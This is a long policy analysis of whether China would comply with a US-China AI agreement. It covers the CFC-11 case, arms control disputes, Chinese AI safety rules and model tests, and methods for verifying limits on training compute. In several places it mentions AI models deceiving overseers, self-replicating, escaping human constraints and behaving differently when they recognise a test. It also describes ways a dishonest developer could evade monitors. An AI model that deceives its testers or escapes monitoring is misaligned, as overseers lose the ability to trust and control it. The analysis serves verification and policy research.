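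Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka and colleagues found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. The simplest explanation was that someone was making the gas again.

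Finding the source took another year. Rigby, Park and colleagues used two stations downwind of China, on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Readings jumped when the wind blew from a place that was emitting the gas, and the researchers used weather models to trace where the air had been. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), they reported that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. The remainder is unexplained because the stations could not detect emissions from western China or much of the rest of the world.

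By then eighteen Chinese companies in ten provinces had told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, that they used CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper and made better foam. The Chinese government began inspecting foam makers. In 2019 eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11, some 10,000 below its annual level in 2014–2017 and no more than before the increase, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) by Park, Western and colleagues. They thought prompt reporting and action by Chinese industry and government had perhaps prevented a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

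None of these studies found that Beijing ordered or approved the production. More likely, it failed to control local firms. This fits what happened with smog in the same two provinces, where local governments underreported pollution and disabled monitors until the central government sent inspection teams. China still broke the treaty, and a partner harmed by the breach might not care who was responsible.

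The right remedy depends on whether a government is cheating or just can't see into its own factories. Outside monitoring helps a government that wants to comply by showing it where to enforce the rules, but the same data can teach a cheating government how to hide better. Since a cheating government would also blame its firms, the best evidence is what happens after exposure. Emissions from eastern China fell back to their old level within about a year of the first published finding, while American complaints about Chinese missile parts for Pakistan have gone on for three decades.

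With AI, Beijing would find it harder to plead ignorance. Only a few Chinese companies can train a frontier model, and the government knows all of them, whereas almost any workshop can mix foam. Local officials could still obstruct inspectors, because provinces compete for data centers and have reason to protect their leading companies.

Verification succeeded in the ozone case, but it would be too slow for an AI agreement. About five years passed between the start of the increase in emissions and the first published warning. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but a similar delay in detecting an AI violation would erase an American lead of a few months.

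### Whether China's arms control record is poor

McGuire writes that China does badly at keeping its arms control commitments, but his essay names no violation. The U.S. State Department's annual report on compliance with arms control agreements uses "violation" for conduct that the United States has determined breaks a binding obligation, and "concern" for conduct that looks suspicious when the facts or the law remain uncertain. The April 2025 edition, which covers 2024, finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, and Syria in violation of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its two entries on China, about biological weapons and nuclear testing, are both concerns.

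The State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons program from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984, so if both dates are right, it was in breach for several years. It has submitted its data declaration every year since 1989 without ever mentioning the program, and the United States has no information showing that China destroyed what was left of it. More recently, American officials have raised concerns about toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions, but they have not been able to call it a violation because such work has medical uses. These assessments come from a rival of China, and some of the evidence may be in the classified annexes to the State Department's report.

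The dispute over nuclear testing shows how long a concern can stay unresolved. China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, then stopped and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In an August 2019 report, the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but did not find a violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the 2020 edition of the report added that China had been blocking access to data from seismic sensors on its territory. In February 2026, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno alleged outright that China had tested and had hidden the explosions by decoupling, which usually means setting off a device in a large underground cavity that muffles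 the shock.

The treaty's monitors could not settle the American charge. Their network recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on June 22, 2020. It can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, but these events were far smaller, and the head of the monitoring organization said that the data alone could not show what caused them. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) explains that inspectors can visit the site only once the treaty is in force. Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, which is partly why the charge can't be proved or disproved.

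China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, answered that China had "always adhered" to the commitment to suspend testing, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). That July, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) presented the 30-year moratorium as proof of Chinese restraint and reliability. Both statements are weak evidence, since a government that had tested in secret would say the same. An offer to let Americans visit the test site would be stronger evidence. In October 2026 the Trump administration was pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites and discussing the idea with Beijing, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. If Beijing accepted visits that included its test site, it would be taking a risk that a government with something to hide usually avoids.

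McGuire's second claim, that China refuses to enter serious arms control agreements in the first place, is better supported. Shen called the American demand for three-way nuclear talks with Russia "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible", arguing that China has far fewer weapons. But McGuire's two claims are somewhat at odds. If Beijing thought it could sign anything and ignore it, it would have little reason to refuse. Its reluctance suggests that it expects some commitments to bind, or at least expects to face consequences for breaking them. That weakens the prediction that China would sign an AI treaty eagerly and cheat at once, but it also implies that China would bargain hard or stay away, which makes an early treaty less likely.

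The public evidence supports calling China's record poor on missile exports, and perhaps in its early years in the Biological Weapons Convention. It doesn't prove the same about nuclear testing. The commercial hacking pledge seems to have worked for a while. On CFC-11, "poor" describes Beijing's supervision of its factories better than its intentions.

### Why these cases do not give a rate of cheating

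Counting China's broken promises is not a reliable way to estimate the chance that it would break an AI agreement, because the count depends on arbitrary choices. The missile pledges could count as one case or three, and the hacking pledge looked kept in 2016 but broken in 2018.

The choice of cases is a bigger source of error, because people write about a promise when something goes wrong. If China had made 40 security promises and kept 36, an analyst who looked only at promises that led to a dispute might find four cases, all broken, and conclude that China always cheats. The record can also err in China's favor, because a breach that nobody detected is counted as a promise kept.

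Even three promises picked at random would be too few to show how often China breaks its promises. If two of the three had been broken, the true rate of broken promises could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence. A long list of kept promises would also be less reassuring than it looks, because states mostly sign agreements to do what they would have done anyway, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). A limit on frontier training would require a real sacrifice, so a good record on easy promises would be a poor guide to whether China would comply.

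Anyone who signs or rejects an agreement because of "China's record" is therefore relying mostly on prior beliefs, supported by a few cases. The cases are more useful for suggesting when China is likely to keep a promise. China reduced its CFC-11 emissions after outsiders could prove the problem and locate it. Its hacking fell when it faced indictments and the threat of sanctions. The missile rules, by contrast, were voluntary and at first vague, and Washington usually lifted its penalties in exchange for a new promise. Three cases can't prove that checking and penalties made the difference, but researchers could test this on a longer list of agreements, chosen before they know how each turned out.

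### Rules, tests and warnings without a treaty

How China handles AI risk when no agreement binds it is a different kind of evidence. Over four years, China has introduced the most extensive and detailed AI regulations in the world, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Companies have to register and test their models. Rules require labels on AI-generated content and restrict companion chatbots, and regulators have begun to write safeguards for AI agents. We would expect little of this regulation if Beijing restrained its companies only when foreigners paid or forced it to.

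Some of these rules fall outside what Americans mean by AI safety. The first were meant to stop AI from disrupting China's control of information online, and a model can pass a test of its political answers and still explain how to culture a pathogen. Enforcement also tends to come in campaigns and to be uneven between them. Sheehan adds that the rules did not dramatically slow innovation. That makes them weaker evidence about whether China would exploit an agreement, because they don't show that Beijing would accept limits that slowed its AI development substantially.

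Sheehan attributes the rules to self-interest. He expects each country to reduce the dangers that threaten its own security, whatever the other does, and doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible for now. If he is right, the fear that China would race ahead while America was careful is partly wrong, because China has its own reasons to be careful. The fear is still reasonable for any danger that Beijing considers small or somebody else's problem.

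In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments organized by a Chinese industry alliance, which covered matters such as testing models for dangerous behavior before release. Outsiders have found it hard to tell how far the companies keep them. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) an F in its summer 2025 AI Safety Index. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company can get a low grade even if it takes safety seriously, and it acknowledges that Chinese companies answer to state regulation more than to voluntary standards. Zhipu had also signed an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a plan for handling severe risks by February 2025, but it missed the deadline, as did some Western signatories.

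The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has been more open. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), its researchers tested 18 models for seven kinds of danger, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, deception of the people in charge, and self-replication. For each danger, they set a yellow line and a red line. Developers should strengthen safeguards if a model crosses the yellow line, and suspend work or withhold the model if it crosses the red line.

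No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without human control. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation because they were good at changing people's minds. The researchers could not rule out that most also belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons. The laboratory drew the lines itself, and the results are well over a year old and describe much weaker models than the best of late 2026. But its list of dangers is close to the one American companies use, so Chinese and American testers would at least understand each other. The tests also give some support to Shultz's complaint that Amodei treated people in China as unconcerned about losing control of AI, since some of them are concerned enough to test for it.

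Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to limit misuse, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far more capable of carrying out a cyberattack than the old one.

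The timing suggests that Moonshot had open weights in mind, since it published them twelve days later and could not have removed anything after that. The step was still modest, because anyone with enough skill can train the missing material back in.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

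The essay matters because, if Beijing believes in the danger, a race looks more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, and China would prefer to keep an agreement as long as the United States did. The essay can't show what Xi believes, but *Qiushi* is read mainly by party officials, so it would be an odd place to try to impress foreigners. A skeptic could answer that the party knows foreigners read *Qiushi* too, and that Beijing had talks with Washington to prepare for by the time the essay appeared.

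Concern, image and commercial interest predict somewhat different behavior, so it may be possible to tell them apart. A company that cares mostly about its image should prefer visible gestures that take little effort, and signing a list of commitments and then disclosing little fits that description. A company that cares mostly about sales should work on the dangers its customers ask about. Moonshot wants foreign businesses to run its models, and it had seen British and American testers publish an assessment of how well Kimi K3 could attack a network, so a weaker hacking score may have been good for business. A company with real concern should also be cautious when caution earns no praise and costs money. The Shanghai tests come closest to this, since the laboratory published findings that reflected badly on popular models, but it is a research institute and was not putting a product launch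 of its own at risk.

A Chinese company can adopt safeguards both out of concern for safety and for commercial reasons, as American companies that sell safety as a feature do. A safeguard adopted for commercial reasons works as well as any other while those reasons last. The motive starts to matter when safety and commercial interest conflict. Suppose a Chinese company's tests showed that its best model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the company kept the weights private even though a domestic rival was about to release a model nearly as good. That decision would lose it customers and would be hard to explain as public relations, especially if the company had told only its regulator.

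## What technical research says could be verified

McGuire's claim that any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify" is true of some promises but plainly false of others. Anyone with enough hardware can test a Chinese model whose weights are public, but no one can verify a promise about intentions. Limits on training fall in between. Governments could check a crude limit today, but it would take several years of engineering before they could check a precise one that left data centers free to do other work.

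### What each promise leaves to check

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips and usually several months. The chips come from very few suppliers, use a lot of electricity, and need a building and staff. A promise not to train models above a certain size therefore involves things that someone could find and count.

To check a promise to test models before release, inspectors would have to know that a company tested the same model it released, and that it ran the tests before the release. Open weights make this fairly easy. A tester could compute the model's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. The tester could then give both governments the fingerprint and the test results. After the release, anyone could download the model, compare the fingerprints and repeat the tests. Americans could check this promise more easily than the Chinese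 could, because most of the best American models are closed.

Outsiders can test a closed model only by sending it questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, points out that a dishonest company might recognize the testers and fake the answers. These tests would also miss any system the public never sees, such as one a government uses for cyberattacks.

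Bans on particular uses of AI are much harder to check. These uses may need very little computing power, and a software change can turn a drone that needs human permission to attack into one that picks its own targets. Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. The Trump-Xi understanding on human involvement in military decisions is also hard to verify. Inspectors could watch exercises and read manuals, but neither would show what a commander did in wartime.

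If one side promises something about the future, such as not to withdraw, monitoring can only help the other side notice a change sooner.

### How large a secret training run would be

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations or more, about 16 times Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, and a developer wanted to finish such a run in 100 days. Each of the developer's chips delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

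operations per chip = 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 3.46 × 10²¹

chips = 10²⁷ ÷ (3.46 × 10²¹) ≈ 290,000

power = 290,000 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 400 megawatts

That is roughly as much electricity as 300,000 American homes use. A site of that size needs heavy power lines and takes months to build. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the site also needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. The chips would cost about $9 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 Nvidia H100s. Many builders, suppliers and utility workers would know the site existed, even if few knew its purpose.

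Finding a data center is much easier than finding out what happens inside it. From orbit, one that answers users' questions looks about the same as one that trains a new model. A data center's size is also a poor clue to whether it is being used for smaller training runs.

| Training run | Operations | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
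| GPT-5 (Epoch's speculative estimate) | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 18,500 | 26 megawatts |
| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch's estimate) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 2.3 megawatts |
| A very strict limit | 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |

Moonshot could have trained Kimi K2.5 on a site that used no more power than a large office building. This estimate leaves out the experiments before the main training run, and Moonshot may have learned a good deal from American models. A secret project starting from nothing would therefore need more. A project meant to overtake American companies during a pause would also have to beat their best existing models, which probably means a run nearer the top of the table.

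Training runs become harder to find each year as developers need less computation to reach the same ability. If they needed only a third as many operations each year, the 400-megawatt run would shrink to about 135 megawatts after one year and 15 after three. Developers can also split the work among ten 40-megawatt sites, each less conspicuous than one 400-megawatt site. But the chips would then have to exchange a lot of data over long distances, which slows the work and creates traffic that an intelligence agency might notice.

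The very strict limit in the table comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that fears superintelligence would wipe out humanity. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10²². No satellite would find 290 chips, so the draft requires governments to track the chips and forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to reach 10²².

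Governments could track new chips fairly well because so few factories can make them, but chips already in use would be harder to track. Even on Epoch's lowest estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include those chips, and Beijing would presumably want Washington to promise not to punish companies that admitted having them.

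### Three ways to check what chips are doing

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to look for verification methods that both governments could accept. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum, an American nonprofit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues. Its twelve authors include the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University.

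Shih and colleagues start by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, an article by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, contains one such claim: "This compute is only being used for inference and not training." (Inference means running a finished model.) A statement like "We develop AI responsibly" is too broad to check. Shih and colleagues then discuss three complementary approaches to checking claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other researchers have described methods that fit each approach, and some that combine them.

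Oversight relies on people who are allowed to inspect. A government declares its large data centers and what each is doing, and inspectors visit, read the records and question employees separately to see whether their accounts agree. A protected channel lets employees report violations. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* adds a newer idea, that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's data for anything suspicious. Governments could start most of this quickly. But these methods work less well where employees could be imprisoned for reporting a violation to foreigners. A state could also staff a secret project with people it trusts.

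Proof relies on calculations that a cheater could not easily fake. In one version, the company records digital fingerprints of its code, its data and the model at many points during training, before it knows which part inspectors will check. The inspectors then pick a short stretch of training at random. A small, sealed group of computers, examined beforehand by both sides, repeats that stretch, and the inspectors learn only whether the result matches the record.

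Random checks can catch false records even when inspectors repeat very little of the work. Suppose a forbidden run would need false records for 5,000 stretches of work, and inspectors repeat one stretch in every thousand, chosen at random. The chance that they miss every false one is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. This assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false record, which is not yet safe to assume. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. Honest records can also fail the check, because the same calculation may give slightly different results on different chips.

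Cryptographers hope eventually to verify training without repeating it. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a company could prove that it had trained a model within the rules while keeping the model secret. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write that recent analyses judge this impractical for the largest models. They disagree, but they also write that no technical means of verifying training exists yet, so current rules based on training compute rely on companies' own reports.

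Infrastructure means the chips and the equipment around them. A chip could have built-in security features that log what it runs. Or inspectors could attach external devices, such as power meters and taps that copy the data passing between chips. If a company declared work that should use 60% of a site's capacity and the meters showed 95%, it would have to explain the difference.

Shih and colleagues judge that the methods vary in maturity, and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and talks with officials and industry. After a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle suffice alone if fully developed.

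| Layer | Approach it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Infrastructure | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Taps on the links between chips | Infrastructure, proof | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Infrastructure, proof | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
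| Whistleblowers | Oversight | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Oversight | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Oversight | Others cannot easily check the evidence |

Six layers of verification do not help much if they all cover the same place. For example, a flawless tap on every declared chip would not reveal an undeclared site. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared models came from the declared training, that those models meet the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that no large hidden data centers exist. Baker and colleagues note that a cheater would exploit whichever of these tasks the inspectors did worst.

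### What works now and what needs years

The RAND, Oxford and MIRI proposals seem to differ on how ready verification is. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that many agreements could work without speculative advances, and that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years with serious effort. MIRI believes its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments carried it out today.

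Much of the disagreement comes from differences over what inspectors would check. MIRI would ban nearly all large-scale training and some research, and would put inspectors beside the chips from the start. Verifying a rule this broad requires less precise instruments. David (in Somerville), who disclaims expertise, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a pause signed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centers to be turned back on.

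So McGuire's claim is too strong, but the practical problem behind it is real. The two governments could verify that a data center was switched off, because it would draw almost no power. But if one country was determined to cheat, the other could not yet verify that a running data center was only answering customers' questions. An agreement that could be checked now would therefore deprive both countries of much of the benefit of their existing AI models, and the United States would probably give up more because it has more chips.

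Other checks are ready or nearly ready. Governments can already look for very large sites, test open-weight models, and set up whistleblower programs and interviews. Reliable taps and meters for whole data centers are some years away, even by the Oxford report's fairly optimistic estimate. Security features built into chips would take longer to have much effect, because manufacturers would have to adopt the designs and companies might have to replace the chips they already own. There is no projected date for detailed checks on AI weapons.

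Engineers have begun to build prototypes. Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a system that repeats some of the work to check whether it matches what the operator declared. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted out racks of H100 servers that a government-funded team tries to fool. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. Amodo's account from the summer of 2026 describes the tests but gives no detection rates, so it does not establish that the devices catch cheaters. Both companies also stand to benefit from optimism about the technology. A site with 290,000 chips would have thousands of racks, and a method that works on one may fail when chips break down, operators change software and thousands of jobs run at once.

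The field is still tiny. nacicankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the first treaty-verification workshop, which had about 40 people. The *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers that May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The Oxford report's "few years" depended on serious efforts, and most governments would not call a few dozen specialists and some pilot racks a serious effort on a matter of national security.

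American companies could use the same tools to check one another, whatever China did. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time, because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals.

### Secret sites, stolen secrets and outdated rules

Skeptics have good reason to worry about secret sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, another MIRI report, assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks, which is realistic when cheating could give it a decisive lead. Inspectors can't visit an undeclared site or install taps to monitor its chips, so finding one depends on intelligence, whistleblowers, records of chip sales and signs of construction or power use.

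These weaker methods may still be enough to deter cheating. If two independent methods each had a 20% chance of exposing a secret site in time, together they would have a 36% chance, slightly more than the 32% needed in Gan's main example. Reaching the 83% needed when a breakout is worth much more would take eight such methods, which is more than anyone has. The methods also aren't fully independent, since a government that keeps a site secret from its own employees protects it from whistleblowers and makes it harder for foreign spies to discover.

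An agreement can make secrecy harder by treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation. Baker and colleagues say inspectors could make this presumption, as they do in nuclear nonproliferation. Washington would then only have to show that it had asked to inspect a suspicious building near a new power line and that China had refused, without proving what was inside.

The fear of stolen secrets is at least as serious, and some methods of catching cheaters make it worse. AI agents that read through an American company's files for a Chinese inspector would be very good at finding both violations and trade secrets. A tap that copies the data passing between chips could copy the model itself. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warned that a partner could also plant a back door in jointly built equipment.

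Engineers try to address this by limiting what leaves the site. In a typical scheme, Lawfare explains, the inspected company runs an agreed program on its private data, which never leave the company, and shows the inspector a verifiable result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that goes further and has no digital part that both sides must trust. It relies on taps, repeated calculations, physical monitoring and analog parts simple enough to inspect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes the same design for use between states with the best hackers in the world, where the equipment must not make the monitored site less secure.

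These are sensible goals, but a design document cannot show that engineers have met them. An American company would be right to refuse such a device until skilled attackers had tried for months to steal information through it and failed. Even a device that leaked nothing about the model would reveal where a country's most important data centers were and roughly how powerful they were, which might be useful to a military planner.

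Rules can also go out of date while everyone obeys them. A limit of 10²⁷ operations might block dangerous models one year but allow them two years later, once developers could train equally capable models with fewer operations. MIRI's proposed agreement would let the two governments revise the limits and would also ban research into better training methods. That ban would be even harder to check, because a researcher can have an idea without using any chips. MIRI concedes that its agreement would give up the American lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

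A rule based on what a model can do would stay useful longer than one based on how much compute went into it, but it depends on good tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they recognize a test. Dong concludes that checking has to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a separate problem. Inspectors could prove that a country had kept to a limit even if that limit no longer protected anyone.

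### What joint trials could measure

In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists used their own instruments to measure nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Washington had suspected the Soviet Union of testing bombs above an agreed size, and the two sides disagreed about how to estimate the size of an underground explosion from its tremor. The experiment helped the arms control talks progress.

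A similar experiment with AI would not need to involve anything secret. American and Chinese engineers could each set up a rack of H200 chips, which were used in Amodo's pilot and which Chinese companies could buy under license in November 2026. They could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Each side would then try to hide unauthorized work from the other's monitors, and both would publish how often they succeeded. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* finds that verification research is among the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals. Dong also wants Chinese and American scientists to work on it together, though a professor's article does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

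The trial would have to be fairly large. If the monitors caught all 30 attempts at cheating, the true rate of missed violations could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. If they caught all 300, it could be no more than about 1% at the same confidence level. The engineers should measure false alarms just as carefully. If monitors at 50 sites each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any given day, the two governments would face one every other day on average, and might soon start ignoring real alarms.

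Engineers could also measure how long the monitors take to detect a violation, how much they slow the data center down, and whether an attacker could extract information through them. Detection time matters most because it limits how much of its lead the United States could lose to cheating.

Even a perfect trial would provide no evidence about sites that China had not declared. China's agreement to take part would also give Washington little evidence of its intentions, because a trial with public models and ordinary chips carries so little risk. A refusal would be more informative, because Beijing could not plausibly claim to be protecting secrets in a model it had already released to the public.

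## Records of Chinese military and surveillance uses of AI

The fear that China would keep using AI for war and repression, no matter what it signed, is the easiest of the four to support from public records, because the Chinese army advertises for much of what it wants. The advertisements are strong evidence of the army's intentions but only weak evidence of what its systems can do. Even if the fear is entirely right, it may not be a reason to refuse an agreement about something else.

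### What the Chinese army has asked for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes requests for proposals, which describe a product and invite companies to bid. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger collection, then read a large share by hand.

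Many PLA units wanted software to help commanders make decisions. One system would predict how certain kinds of events unfold, and another would control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Other units wanted to find American ships and submarines, jam satellite signals, or make and detect deepfakes. The researchers think the PLA is especially keen on decision aids because it doubts its officers' judgment.

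Some later procurement requests from the Chinese military name DeepSeek. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit that asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, answer questions and analyze flight paths. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui Province, wanted a simulated network with DeepSeek built in for practicing cyberattacks. Over about six months in 2025, dozens of procurement documents requested tools based on DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista 2026) reports that researchers have also used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to help train defense systems.

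The Pentagon's latest report on the Chinese military, the *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), lists Chinese investment in AI for unmanned vehicles, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. But it also says the PLA was "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts" for this kind of warfare. The report mostly covers 2024, and both the models and the army's plans for them have probably changed since.

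None of this is unusual for a large army. The Pentagon launched its own platform in December 2025 to give millions of its staff access to commercial AI models, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025).

### From a request to a working system

A request is good evidence of intention because it is written for Chinese companies, and a unit that misdescribed what it wanted would get the wrong product. But most of the requests had small budgets, many had deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think many were trials. Thousands of small trials could reflect a plan made in Beijing or the separate interests of many officers, so it is less clear whose intention the requests show.

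Contract awards are somewhat better evidence. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related awards that the PLA announced in the same two years. Only 338 of the 1,560 winning organizations received more than one, which fits the idea that the PLA was experimenting. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA were still the leading winners. An award shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered on time or that soldiers used the product.

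Both collections omit secret purchases, which may include the most capable systems, so the public record could make the PLA look less advanced than it is. It could also make the PLA look more advanced by including projects that failed. The 9,000 requests are no longer online. The CSET researchers withheld references to individual documents because of their sensitivity, so anyone who wants to check a quotation has to ask them for the source.

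Patents are usually weaker evidence than contracts, because an inventor has to describe an idea but does not have to build a product or find a buyer. A patent from a military university on a new way to guide drones shows that someone there thought of the method, but the inventor may have filed the patent to help earn a promotion.

Evidence that the systems work has to come from later stages, such as exercises, equipment issued to ordinary units, or combat. The Defense Department reported that AI and unmanned systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training. Researchers could learn more by picking 50 procurement requests and checking whether each led to an award, a delivery and an exercise. If 40 of them left no trace after the award, the requests would look much less alarming, though some of those systems might have become secret.

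### Surveillance, censorship and exports

Some of the PLA's requests were for surveillance technology that could recognize faces and vehicles, identify people by how they walk, and recover deleted data from phones. One request was for a system to score people by the dangerous websites they had registered on, such as gambling and loan sites. The researchers could not tell whether the phone users to be monitored were soldiers or ordinary citizens. The distinction matters because most armies watch their own staff for signs that foreign spies could blackmail them.

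The civilian government openly wants the same technology. CSET has translated a Chinese guide that urges governments to use AI models to speed up paperwork, predict natural disasters and enhance surveillance. China's 2023 rules on generative AI also require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so a company that offers a chatbot in China has to build censorship into it.

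The evidence on exports is weaker. Pentagon officials wrote that China "exports its version of digital authoritarianism globally", but a sale does not show how the buyer uses the product. A foreign police force could use Chinese cameras to find stolen cars or protest organizers. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare what the police did before and after buying the system, and check whether they could have bought something similar elsewhere.

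The general prediction that these uses would continue is about as safe as any in this debate, but it would also be hard to refute. If the PLA stopped publishing requests for surveillance tools the year after an agreement, it might have stopped buying them or might still be buying them without advertising.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The first military use of AI that the United States and China jointly ruled out was launching nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, then said Washington would seek a global accord on the subject, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

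Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, an expert said of a possible agreement with China that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree", according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The two leaders did not reach that agreement at Woodside. Camp and Bachman write that American officials hoped for progress at the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but again got none. Sullivan discussed AI with Xi in China later that summer. The two sides finally agreed on November 16 in Lima, at Biden's last meeting with Xi as president.

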